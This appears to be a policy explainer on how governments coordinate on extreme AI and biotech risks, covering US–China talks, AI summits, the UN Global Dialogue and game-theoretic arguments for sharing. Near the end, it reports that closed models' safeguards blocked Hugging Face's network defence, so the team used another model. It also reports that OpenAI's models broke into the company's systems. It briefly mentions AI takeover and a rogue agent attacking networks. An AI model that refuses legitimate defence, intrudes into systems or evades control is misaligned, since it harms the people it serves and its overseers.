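# How governments coordinate research and policy on extreme technological risks

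## What governments coordinate on, and the forms it takes

Governments coordinate on extreme technological risk when they work together to reduce the chance that a technology harms a large share of humanity. This work began with nuclear weapons. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) notes that they gave people the first practical means to cause their own extinction. By the 1970s states had signed treaties on both nuclear and biological arms. Much of the work now concerns AI and biotechnology. In November 2023 the United States, China and 27 others signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a line for warning each other of AI incidents. No worldwide treaty limits what an AI developer may build, and most of the work is less formal than treaty-making. Officials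 compare their concerns, and testing bodies try out each other's methods.

### What counts as an extreme risk

Three terms recur, and they overlap.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of something about as final. In 2022, the US Congress defined the term narrowly in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, where it covers only the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The Global Priorities Project also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, such as a disaster whose survivors could never rebuild a society. Most researchers use the wider sense. One example is AI systems coming to run the economy and the armed forces, with people never able to regain control. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, lists "human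 disempowerment" among the most significant consequences of AI. A biological example is a pathogen designed to be deadlier than nature allows. Very lethal pathogens tend to kill their hosts before they can spread, which limits natural lethality, but genetic engineering might remove that trade-off. Even so, an existential catastrophe would require the pathogen to kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected and to reach people all over the world, which would be very difficult.

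A global catastrophic risk is less severe, because people might recover. The US statute defines it as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. AI-run cyberattacks that knocked out power and payment systems on several continents for months would count, as would a natural influenza pandemic that killed a few hundred million people.

An extreme technological risk is a risk, created or increased by a technology, of harm to a large share of humanity. The most severe are existential risks that come from technology. An example from AI is a model that coaches a terrorist group through making a pathogen. An example from biology is the escape from a laboratory of a bird-flu strain that researchers had altered to spread between people. The definition excludes natural pandemics and asteroids because their cause is not technological. This requirement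 excludes no AI risks, since AI is itself a technology, so it matters almost entirely in biology.

The cause of a risk matters within government because it affects who leads the response. Suppose hundreds of people in two countries fall ill with an unfamiliar flu. If the virus jumped from poultry, the health ministry leads and contacts its counterparts abroad. If it leaked from a laboratory, the science ministry that funded the laboratory will face questions and has a stake in the answers. If somebody released it on purpose, the case belongs to the police, the intelligence services and the diplomats responsible for the biological weapons ban. Nobody may know the cause in the first week, and a government that has not agreed in advance who leads will have to use that week to decide.

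The strength of the evidence also depends on where the boundary of a risk is drawn. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little for judging the risk from a laboratory accident or an engineered germ. For AI, they found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling. They advise governments to write plans where the evidence is adequate and fund research where it isn't, which would mean planning for natural pandemics and funding studies of AI risk. Their finding on AI is now dated, though. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that by July 2026 government analysts had documented hostile states using advanced models to automate cyberattacks. Officials should no longer be waiting for evidence on that particular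 risk.

Definitions also affect which risks an office can ignore. A permanent AI takeover that left everybody alive would not be an existential risk under the US statute, although it would be under the wider definition. This matters little for the statute itself, because it requires a single assessment that also covers global catastrophic risks. But a unit whose mandate covered only "existential" risks, in the statute's sense, would have grounds to leave such a takeover to another office. The same law also has a less severe category, "catastrophic incident", for disasters that cause extraordinary casualties or damage in an area. A severe hurricane fits this category, and an emergency agency can deal with one without consulting another government.

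Some risks fall under more than one government department. The first consequence of AI that Willis and colleagues list is that it makes other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, and Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) argues that governments cannot handle man-made risks in isolation. For example, if an AI model helped a terrorist start an outbreak, an AI institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks) could find the fault in the model, but the health ministry would have to deal with the outbreak.

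### From talk to treaty

The forms of coordination differ mainly in what a government has to hand over.

Exchanging views is one of the least demanding forms of coordination. Officials tell each other what they fear and intend, but their governments remain free to act as they choose. A promise to talk demands even less. For example, *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the United States, China and Russia pledged in November 2026 to discuss reducing nuclear risks.

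Producing shared evidence requires more from governments. They let one group of scientists write a common account of a risk, and each government accepts that the account may embarrass it or contradict its own analysts. No government has to act on the findings, but a minister who has endorsed them will find it harder to claim later that the danger isn't real.

In joint testing, AI institutes run the same tests on the same model, or divide the work and compare results. This requires someone to give foreign testers access to a model, or to show them tests that reveal what the home government fears. Exchanging advice about testing demands less of governments, but people often confuse it with joint testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US–China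 dialogue "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He was describing an exchange of advice, which doesn't involve sharing a model.

In joint research, two or more governments plan and fund work that takes years. Each may fund its own scientists, or they may pay into a common fund that supports the best proposals from any country. Finance ministries dislike common funds because their taxpayers may end up paying for a laboratory abroad. Security services object because work on how a pathogen spreads or how a safeguard fails is often dual-use, meaning that it can serve harmful ends as well as good ones.

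Notification agreements cost little, but they oblige a government to admit to an accident quickly, perhaps to a rival. Their value depends on how they define the events that must be reported. Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's binding rules on outbreaks, a state must report an event within 24 hours of assessing it as a possible international emergency. The new US–China channel has no public definition of what must be reported. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

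Binding limits, under which a state gives up the right to do something, are the most demanding form of coordination. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, gave up the right to develop or stockpile biological weapons.

These forms are ordered by how much they demand of governments, but governments do not always adopt them in that order. The GCSP piece comes close to suggesting that they do, claiming that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime and that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew out of narrow, practical steps. But states agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 and only in 1986 agreed to send each other yearly information about their laboratories and outbreaks. Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue and a notification channel together, with no joint research in between.

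### Who speaks, and what gets written down

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In official dialogues (Track 1), every delegate speaks for a government. Unofficial dialogues bring together experts from outside government (Track 2), sometimes with officials who attend in a private capacity (Track 1.5). Experts there can suggest ideas that a minister could not risk being seen to support, and officials can listen without agreeing to anything.

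*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects both official and unofficial statements, which differ in how strongly they describe the risks. At Bletchley, governments wrote that "substantial risks" might arise from misuse or from problems of control. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series for whose statements no government had to answer, warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Its signatories, who include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, called for red lines that, if crossed, would require an AI system to be shut down immediately. Wasil and Durgin chose their quotations by hand and looked only for people who acknowledge extreme risks, so the collection is good evidence of how far each kind of statement can go, but not of how many experts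 agree.

After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, and it is useful to compare them. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts of the September agreement, which match almost phrase for phrase. This suggests that the negotiators had a common text. But the White House writes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Berkowitz reports a White House claim that the two sides had agreed on the new name. China's foreign ministry, in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it respected "the US side's wording". The name makes no practical difference, but the episode shows that "the two sides agreed" in one government's readout is that government's claim.

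Governments sometimes make commitments that never appear in an official summary of their talks. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways, first that humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" starts without a human. The first version is much broader, because it would cover choosing a single target, which is hardly a major operation. Without a text, nobody can say which version the presidents meant.

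A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notice or a visit, that lowers the chance that one state misreads another. A country that announces a missile test beforehand, for example, gives up very little and keeps its neighbour from mistaking the launch for an attack. Verification means checking whether a state does what it promised without relying on its word. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer or a program picked a target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding. For now the understanding can reassure both sides, but neither can hold the other to it.

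### Which parts of a government take part

Many government offices have a role in assessing extreme risks. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to lead the US assessment of global catastrophic risk, and to coordinate with sixteen named groups of officials, including those from the State Department, the Treasury and the Geological Survey. The law dates from December 2022 and doesn't name an AI institute. The closest match on its list is the Commerce Department's under secretary for standards and technology, whose agency later housed one.

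Foreign ministries want stable relations and a forum where their country has influence. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue with Washington and also asked for a central role for the United Nations.

Economic officials run the US–China talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's commerce ministry as placing the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, with Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent in charge of both. Bessent wants to prevent misunderstandings and get direct alerts about serious incidents, and he also wants American laboratories to stay ahead. The arrangement gives AI the attention of officials who can reach their presidents, but it probably also exposes the AI talks to disputes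 over tariffs.

Science and commerce ministries bring research budgets and technical standards. Their AI institutes want methods that work across countries. In a 2024 strategy that Wasil and Durgin quote, the US institute hoped for a shared set of safety tests that institutes in different countries could use. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls chip exports. On 16 November 2026, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese officials could reasonably be unsure which of the two policies reflects the department's intentions.

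Health ministries want early warning of outbreaks and faster vaccines and treatments, and they generally gain from openness. Defence ministries need more secrecy. They want to avoid an accidental war, but they also want the speed that AI offers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. Legislators write the mandates and approve the funding but rarely join the talks themselves. Two members of the US House took part in a meeting on steps that the US government could take against AI misuse and loss of control without regretting them later (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

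The main bodies and talks at the end of 2026 are these:

| Body or talks | Members | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | United States, China | Risks and benefits of AI; warnings of AI incidents | None; parallel announcements |
| US–China–Russia declaration | United States, China, Russia | Nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons | Political declaration |
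| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | AI governance | None |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Evidence on AI | None; advisory |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) | Government AI institutes, with those of the United States and United Kingdom among the founders | Testing and measuring AI models | None; voluntary |
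| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere | Extreme risks from AI | None; unofficial |
| Biological Weapons Convention | More than 180 states | Ban on biological weapons | Binding treaty, without inspections |
| International Health Regulations | More than 190 states | Outbreak reporting and response | Binding |

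## Making the case for joint work

An official who wants to work with other governments on an extreme risk usually has to ask a finance ministry for money. The ministry will want to know why its taxpayers should pay and why the work needs other countries. The official can offer two good arguments. First, protection against a global disaster benefits everybody, so a country acting alone will spend too little on it. Second, talks can change what rivals expect of each other, and therefore what they do.

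### Why countries spend too little on their own

A public good, such as street lighting, benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and doesn't run out as more people benefit. A lower chance of a worldwide catastrophe is a public good for the whole world, so every government has a reason to free-ride, or leave the cost to others.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, an average loss of $10 billion a year. A $40 million research programme that cut this year's chance by 1% would save the world $100 million on average, so the world should fund it. But a country that would bear 25% of the loss, roughly the US share of world output, would gain only $25 million, so it won't pay for the programme alone. Countries that would together bear 60% of the loss would gain $60 million, so they will pay for it jointly.

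| Who pays the $40 million | Share of the loss | Average gain | Gain minus cost | Lowest yearly chance of disaster at which paying makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 25% | $25 million | −$15 million | 1 in 625 |
| A group of countries | 60% | $60 million | +$20 million | 1 in 1,500 |
| The whole world | 100% | $100 million | +$60 million | 1 in 2,500 |

Free-riding can continue inside the group. Say it has three members, which would bear 25%, 18% and 17% of the loss. If the smallest refuses to pay, the other two still get a benefit of $43 million for their $40 million, so they might go ahead without its contribution, and it would benefit for free. An agreement that starts only when all three have signed reduces the temptation to refuse, though the smallest may suspect that the others would go ahead anyway.

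The Global Priorities Project's 2017 report, funded by Finland's foreign ministry, argues that governments neglect existential risks, first because reducing them is a public good. It adds that most of the people who would benefit haven't been born and cannot vote. Many of the risks are also new, so few existing treaties or agencies fit them. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember an example, which is a poor guide to disasters that have never happened. They also respond weakly to the scale of a harm. In a 1992 study cited in the report, three groups were asked what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and they answered $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

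Free-riding is especially hard to stop between countries. A national government can tax its citizens to pay for clean air, but nobody can tax governments, and each can stay out of an agreement. The report's main evidence that governments can still cooperate is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It came into force in 1989, a few years after scientists found the damage, and nearly every state has ratified it, although no central body enforces it. The precedent is a little less encouraging than it sounds, because the protocol restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that stay out, whereas a country that ignores a research programme on engineered viruses loses no trade.

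More than 50 researchers and policymakers helped the project choose three recommendations from over 100 proposals. These were rules for research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and more diplomatic attention to existential risk in general. None was specifically about AI, so an official working on AI can cite the report for its economics but will need another source for a plan.

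Later government work supports the same general conclusion. Willis and colleagues found that global catastrophic risk has been rising, and that the maturity of global governance and coordination is one of four factors that drive it. They recommended more international dialogue and collaboration. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates their assessment to late October 2024. The U.S. Code requires a new one only every ten years, so an official who wants a current view of AI can't wait for the next edition.

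In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), treasury minister Andrew Leigh also makes the case in a finance ministry's terms. He adds two reasons for underspending. Companies can profit from a more powerful technology, but much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to their rivals and to later generations. Politicians also get little credit for preventing a disaster. He points out that SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks had given plenty of warning before COVID, yet many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests in early 2020. The lecture doesn't commit any money, but it is useful to quote when making the case to a treasury because the speaker is a treasury minister.

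A sceptical economist could reply that a large country should simply pay for prevention itself. One participant in the forum discussion *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* argues that existential risks differ from problems like overfishing, where a country that restrains its own fleet usually loses if others keep fishing. A country that prevented a catastrophe alone would still gain enormously.

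Jones (2025) quantifies this objection in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* US agencies value a life at about $10 million when assessing safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next twenty years, spending 5% of GDP a year might be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Jones, a Stanford economist, also models the right share of GDP to spend as the product of three quantities: how strongly the risk responds to spending, how large the risk is, and how much people value the rest of their lives compared with a year's consumption. Cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180 give 1.8% of GDP. In most of the cases he tries, the answer is at least 1%, which for the US is more than $310 billion. In an interview with his business school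 (Stanford GSB, 2026), he said he couldn't give the exact figure but that it was far above present spending.

If Jones is even roughly right, the United States has good reason to spend a lot without waiting for other countries. But a country that pays alone will stop too early. If the first $12 million of the $40 million programme brings half of the reduction in risk and the remaining $28 million brings the other half, the country with 25% of the loss gains $12.5 million from each half. It will pay for the first half but not the second, although the second is worth $50 million to the world. The larger group gains $30 million from the second half, so it will pay for both. Spending at home also does little to reduce some risks, such as a careless laboratory in another country.

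Jones's estimate covers all spending on AI risk, most of which could be domestic, so it doesn't show that any particular joint programme is worth its cost. It is most useful for answering the complaint that the case depends on caring about people in the distant future. Finance ministries usually discount future benefits, which produces odd results over centuries. Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today counts for more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. Officials don't need to win an argument about discounting, because Jones gets his large numbers while giving future generations no weight.

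### How talks can change what rivals do

The public-goods argument treats other countries as possible contributors. Between rivals, the obstacle is more often a lack of trust. For example, two governments might each discover a way to defeat a safeguard that AI developers in both countries use. Each can share its discovery so that the other country's developers can fix the fault, or withhold it and perhaps exploit it. The table gives illustrative scores for one government, and the other faces the same choices.

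| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 4 | 0 |
| **Withhold** | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both share. But a government that shares alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to share. If that probability is *p*, sharing scores 4*p* on average and withholding scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Sharing is at least as good once *p* reaches 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 50% expects 2 from sharing and 2.5 from withholding, so it withholds. If talks raise its estimate to 70%, with the payoffs unchanged, it expects 2.8 from sharing and 2.7 from withholding, so it shares.

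A government's promise to share is weak evidence that it will. Even a government that plans to withhold wants its rival to share, because it then scores 3 instead of 2, so it will promise to share anyway. Officials can partly overcome this problem by starting with a small disclosure. If they choose one that leaves a lone sharer with 1 instead of 0, sharing makes sense even if the probability that the rival will share is only 1/2. Each disclosure the rival makes in return is then better evidence of its intentions than its promises are.

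Now suppose the secret is more valuable, so that a government that withholds while its rival shares scores 5. Even a government certain that its rival will share does better by withholding, because it scores 5 instead of 4. No amount of trust changes this, so the two sides need some kind of enforcement. The expected penalty for cheating has to be greater than the 1 point gained by cheating, so a penalty of 4 works only if the chance of catching a cheat is more than one in four. If nobody can check whether a government has kept its promise, the expected penalty is zero, however severe the threatened one.

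Repeated dealings can sometimes replace a formal penalty. A government that cheats gains 1 today, but if its rival then stops sharing for good, it loses 2 in every later round. That is enough to deter it if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This stops working if a government expects to win so decisively that later rounds won't matter. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an opinion piece by the centre's director, Thomas Greminger, quotes President Trump describing AI in roughly this way: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Greminger thinks this attitude is dangerous.

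Greminger argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe and that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to talk. He points to past cooperation on ozone, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation, and to recent UN agreements on cybercrime and the oceans. He may well be right, but rivals who agree to talk may still withhold information. In the second version of the game, both governments see the danger and would prefer 4 to 2, yet both withhold. The argument for talks is therefore much stronger on subjects where a rival could exploit little of what is shared. A warning that a rogue AI agent is attacking computer networks probably gives a rival little to exploit, while the details of an unpatched weakness in military software could give it a great deal.

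Rivals also have to interpret mixed signals. In September 2026, Bessent proposed the channel for AI incidents to Vice Premier He Lifeng. The same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A Chinese official estimating the chance that Washington would share a warning could have found evidence that week for a high or a low estimate. Regular contact between the people who would send the warning should narrow the range of plausible estimates somewhat.

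### When the probabilities are guesses

Finance ministry officials who read the $40 million example will ask where the 1 in 1,000 came from, and for most extreme risks there isn't a good answer. The Australian Treasury lecture cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century. It also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median answers put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These estimates are opinions, whereas a house insurer can base its estimates on the number of past fires.

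Willis and colleagues decided not to base their assessment on probabilities. They thought the evidence was too limited for many of the risks, and worried that putting dangers as different as volcanoes and AI on a single scale would obscure more than it clarified. They found published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to over 80%. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object more broadly to choosing policies by multiplying uncertain probabilities by enormous losses. They consider the method hard to justify and inconsistent with good practice in disaster planning and climate science.

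The objection is a good one, but a ministry can decide without an exact probability by asking how low the chance would have to be before the programme stopped being worthwhile. For the group of countries in the example, that threshold is 1 in 1,500. The official can then ask whether anybody in the ministry is confident that the true chance is lower, which is a fairer question than whether they believe it is 1 in 1,000. The same calculation shows how fragile the free-rider argument can be, because a country that would bear 25% of the loss would pay for the whole programme if it thought the chance was 1 in 600.

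The assumed 1% reduction is more doubtful than the probability. If the programme cut the risk by only half as much, the group would spend $40 million to gain $30 million and should refuse. Jones is also unsure how much spending would reduce the risk. His central case assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove, but he tries values from zero to 99%, a range that mostly reflects how little anyone knows. Spending fails his test mainly when the risk is low and the spending also does little to reduce it.

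It helps to describe the disaster as a sequence of events, as Willis and colleagues did. Suppose a terrorist gets advice from an AI model, orders DNA from a company that doesn't check its customers, and assembles a virus before any hospital notices unusual cases. A ministry can't measure the probability of the whole sequence, but it can find out how many companies check their orders and what it would cost to get the rest to do so. An official could ask for a small first grant to improve that step, and for more only if the checks start to catch test orders.

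### Leaks, lost time and lost innovation

Security services reasonably worry that dual-use research will give a rival something dangerous. One team described in the Australian Treasury lecture made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from ordered DNA fragments over six months for about $100,000. Such work may help vaccine research, but a detailed account of it would also interest a weapons programme.

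The official should count leaks as a cost of the programme. In the earlier example the group comes out $20 million ahead. If leaks raised the chance of the disaster by a third of 1%, they would cost the group $20 million and wipe out that gain. Topics differ greatly in how much they leak, so the official should choose them carefully. The risk of leaks also weakens any proposal that doesn't specify exactly what would cross the border. Rivals may also care about relative advantage, and refuse to share something harmless because it would save the other side a year of work.

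A related suspicion is that the side that is behind will use talks to catch up, by asking the leader to slow down or to relax trade restrictions in return for a good atmosphere. This has some basis, since Roytburg reports that looser US controls on advanced chips were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. But the side that is behind also worries that safety measures will be used to hold it back. At the UN Security Council that week, Pakistan, a founding member of a Chinese-led AI organisation, warned that such measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

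Talks give the weaker side more time only if the stronger side gives something up for them. Exchanging warnings about accidents doesn't require anyone to slow down or relax a trade restriction. A finance ministry could reasonably insist that the talks stay separate from trade concessions and produce something specific by a set date. An agreement to pause development, however, requires the leader to give up a real advantage, so the leader needs a way to check that its rival has paused too.

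The Trump administration's stated objection is that shared rules would hold back American innovation. Shortly before he met Xi in September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). There is a serious economic argument behind this objection. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept for much faster growth from AI. He found that if AI also reduced deaths, for example by curing diseases, fairly large risks could be worth taking. On that view, a rule that delays a cure by five years also leads to deaths.

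Most joint work between governments, such as comparing tests or warning each other of accidents, places no limits on developers. This is presumably why an administration that rejects global rules could propose a channel for reporting incidents. Public money can also speed up work on safeguards that companies have little reason to pay for themselves, such as faster detection of new viruses.

The objection applies more strongly to some of the AI companies' requests. Roytburg notes that extensive testing and a coordinated pace of development would be easiest for a few rich firms to manage. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models broke into his company's systems that summer, his team tried to defend itself with closed American models. Their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Governments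 that want common safeguards should work out beforehand how network defenders would get past them, and what compliance would cost a company with twenty employees.

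## Choosing a forum

Once an official has the money for joint work, they next decide which governments to invite. The talks can be between two governments, among a chosen group such as the G7 (seven large rich democracies) or the guests at an AI summit, or open to every state, usually at the United Nations. The choice affects how quickly governments can agree, how candidly their delegates can speak, and whether the result binds the states that matter and is seen as legitimate by other countries.

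The United States and China matter most for extreme risks from AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%. Many more states would matter for a laboratory leak, because dozens of countries have laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

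| | Two governments | A chosen group | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Weeks or months, if both leaders want a result | Months to a year | Usually years |
| **Candour** | High, because few people are in the room | Moderate, and lower as the group grows | Low, because most speeches are public |
| **Legitimacy elsewhere** | Low | Depends on who was left out | High |
| **Power to bind the states that matter** | Good, if they are the two | Members only | Weak, except in the Security Council |

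Larger groups are slower to agree when every member must consent. If each government has a 99% chance of accepting a text and decides independently, two governments will both accept it 98% of the time, a group of 29 will do so 75% of the time, and all 193 members of the UN only 14% of the time. In practice, governments influence one another. Small countries often follow a bloc or a large ally, which improves the odds, though a rival may refuse a text simply because the other side likes it. Drafters can also improve the odds by deleting whatever anybody objects to, which is a large part of why big meetings produce vague texts. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, telling an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

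The General Assembly can avoid this by voting, but its resolutions on subjects like AI aren't binding, and the outvoted states may be the ones whose behaviour has to change.

A forum's legitimacy affects whether governments enforce its rules. If ten countries agree on a rule for AI developers, a company that dislikes it can move its data centre to an eleventh, whose government has little reason to enforce a rule it had no part in writing. Most governments are in the eleventh country's position. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) cites a UN count in which only seven countries, all developed, belonged to every major AI governance initiative.

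### The AI summits

The British government opened the summit series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It chose the guests and focused mainly on the risks from the most advanced AI models. All the governments present, including China's, signed the declaration. Signing was fairly easy, since the text called for little beyond more research and another meeting.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then promised to work out the point at which a model's risks become severe. China sent a delegation to the ministers' meeting but did not sign. It had no part in the leaders' session, where the signatories were the United States and its allies or close partners, and this may have made it less willing to join a text that followed from that session.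 Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds that the companies would set themselves. Governments also agreed in Seoul to link their AI institutes, which led to the Network.

France named its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave more time to investment, jobs and energy use. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and said too little about national security.

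India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026, moved further towards adoption and development. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, which focused on spreading the benefits of AI and offered voluntary initiatives. The United States and China both signed, though the United States still opposed global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected it.

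The number of signatures has nearly tripled since Bletchley, while attention to extreme risk has shrunk. Each host sets an agenda that suits its own industry and diplomacy. The additional participants also include governments with no large AI developers at home, for which a shortage of computers and trained staff is a more immediate problem than a rogue model. The change of administration in Washington in January 2025 probably mattered as much as either of these factors. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*, a report from September 2025, notes that the first three summits produced only non-binding pledges. But the AI institutes that formed around the first two have outlasted the declarations, and they do work that a summit can't.

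An official who wants extreme risk back on the agenda should approach the next host while it is still planning the meeting. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* identifies the 2027 Swiss AI Summit in Geneva as the next meeting. But each new host can change the agenda, so work that needs several years should have a permanent office elsewhere.

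### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state. The UN General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), passed by consensus in August 2025 and made it a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners meet once a year for at most two days. Subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, human rights, open-source models and the shortage of skills and computing power in poorer countries, but the dialogue cannot cover military AI. The UN secretariat has to support it from existing resources. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary at the end of each session. Governments don't negotiate that summary, so it doesn't commit them to anything.

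The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries. Estimates of total attendance range from 2,200 people (the Global Network Initiative) to more than 4,200 (*Dialogue as Governance*, a 2026 post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!), so the figure is too uncertain to base an argument on. The delegates' rank is more informative. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that over 60 ministers attended. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States took part at working level, and its delegate, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth.

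The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. AI's promise needs weighing against its risks. Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI. Human rights, especially the protection of children, should count at every stage. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Loss of control and AI-assisted weapons are not among the four areas. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report*, campaigners had asked for the summary to include prohibitions on, among other things, AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

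Governments' priorities explain much of this result. The consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). The EJIL: Talk! post compares the statements that delegations made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The post identifies access to AI technology as the one theme on which most governments might make commitments. It found very little about where governments could deal with AI as a threat to peace and security.

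For extreme risk, the Dialogue is mainly useful for finding out what about 160 governments want and what they might accept in return for supporting safety measures. A country that hopes for help with computing power may well support common tests if the help includes training people to run those tests.

The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could produce a little more. The resolution requires the co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. An official could try to get a sentence on severe AI incidents into that text. There may not be another chance, because the General Assembly has not yet decided whether the Dialogue will continue after 2027.

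### The Security Council

The Security Council is the one UN body that can bind every state on peace and security. In 2004, it required all states to outlaw helping terrorists get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It needs only nine votes out of fifteen, so it can act fast, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a decision.

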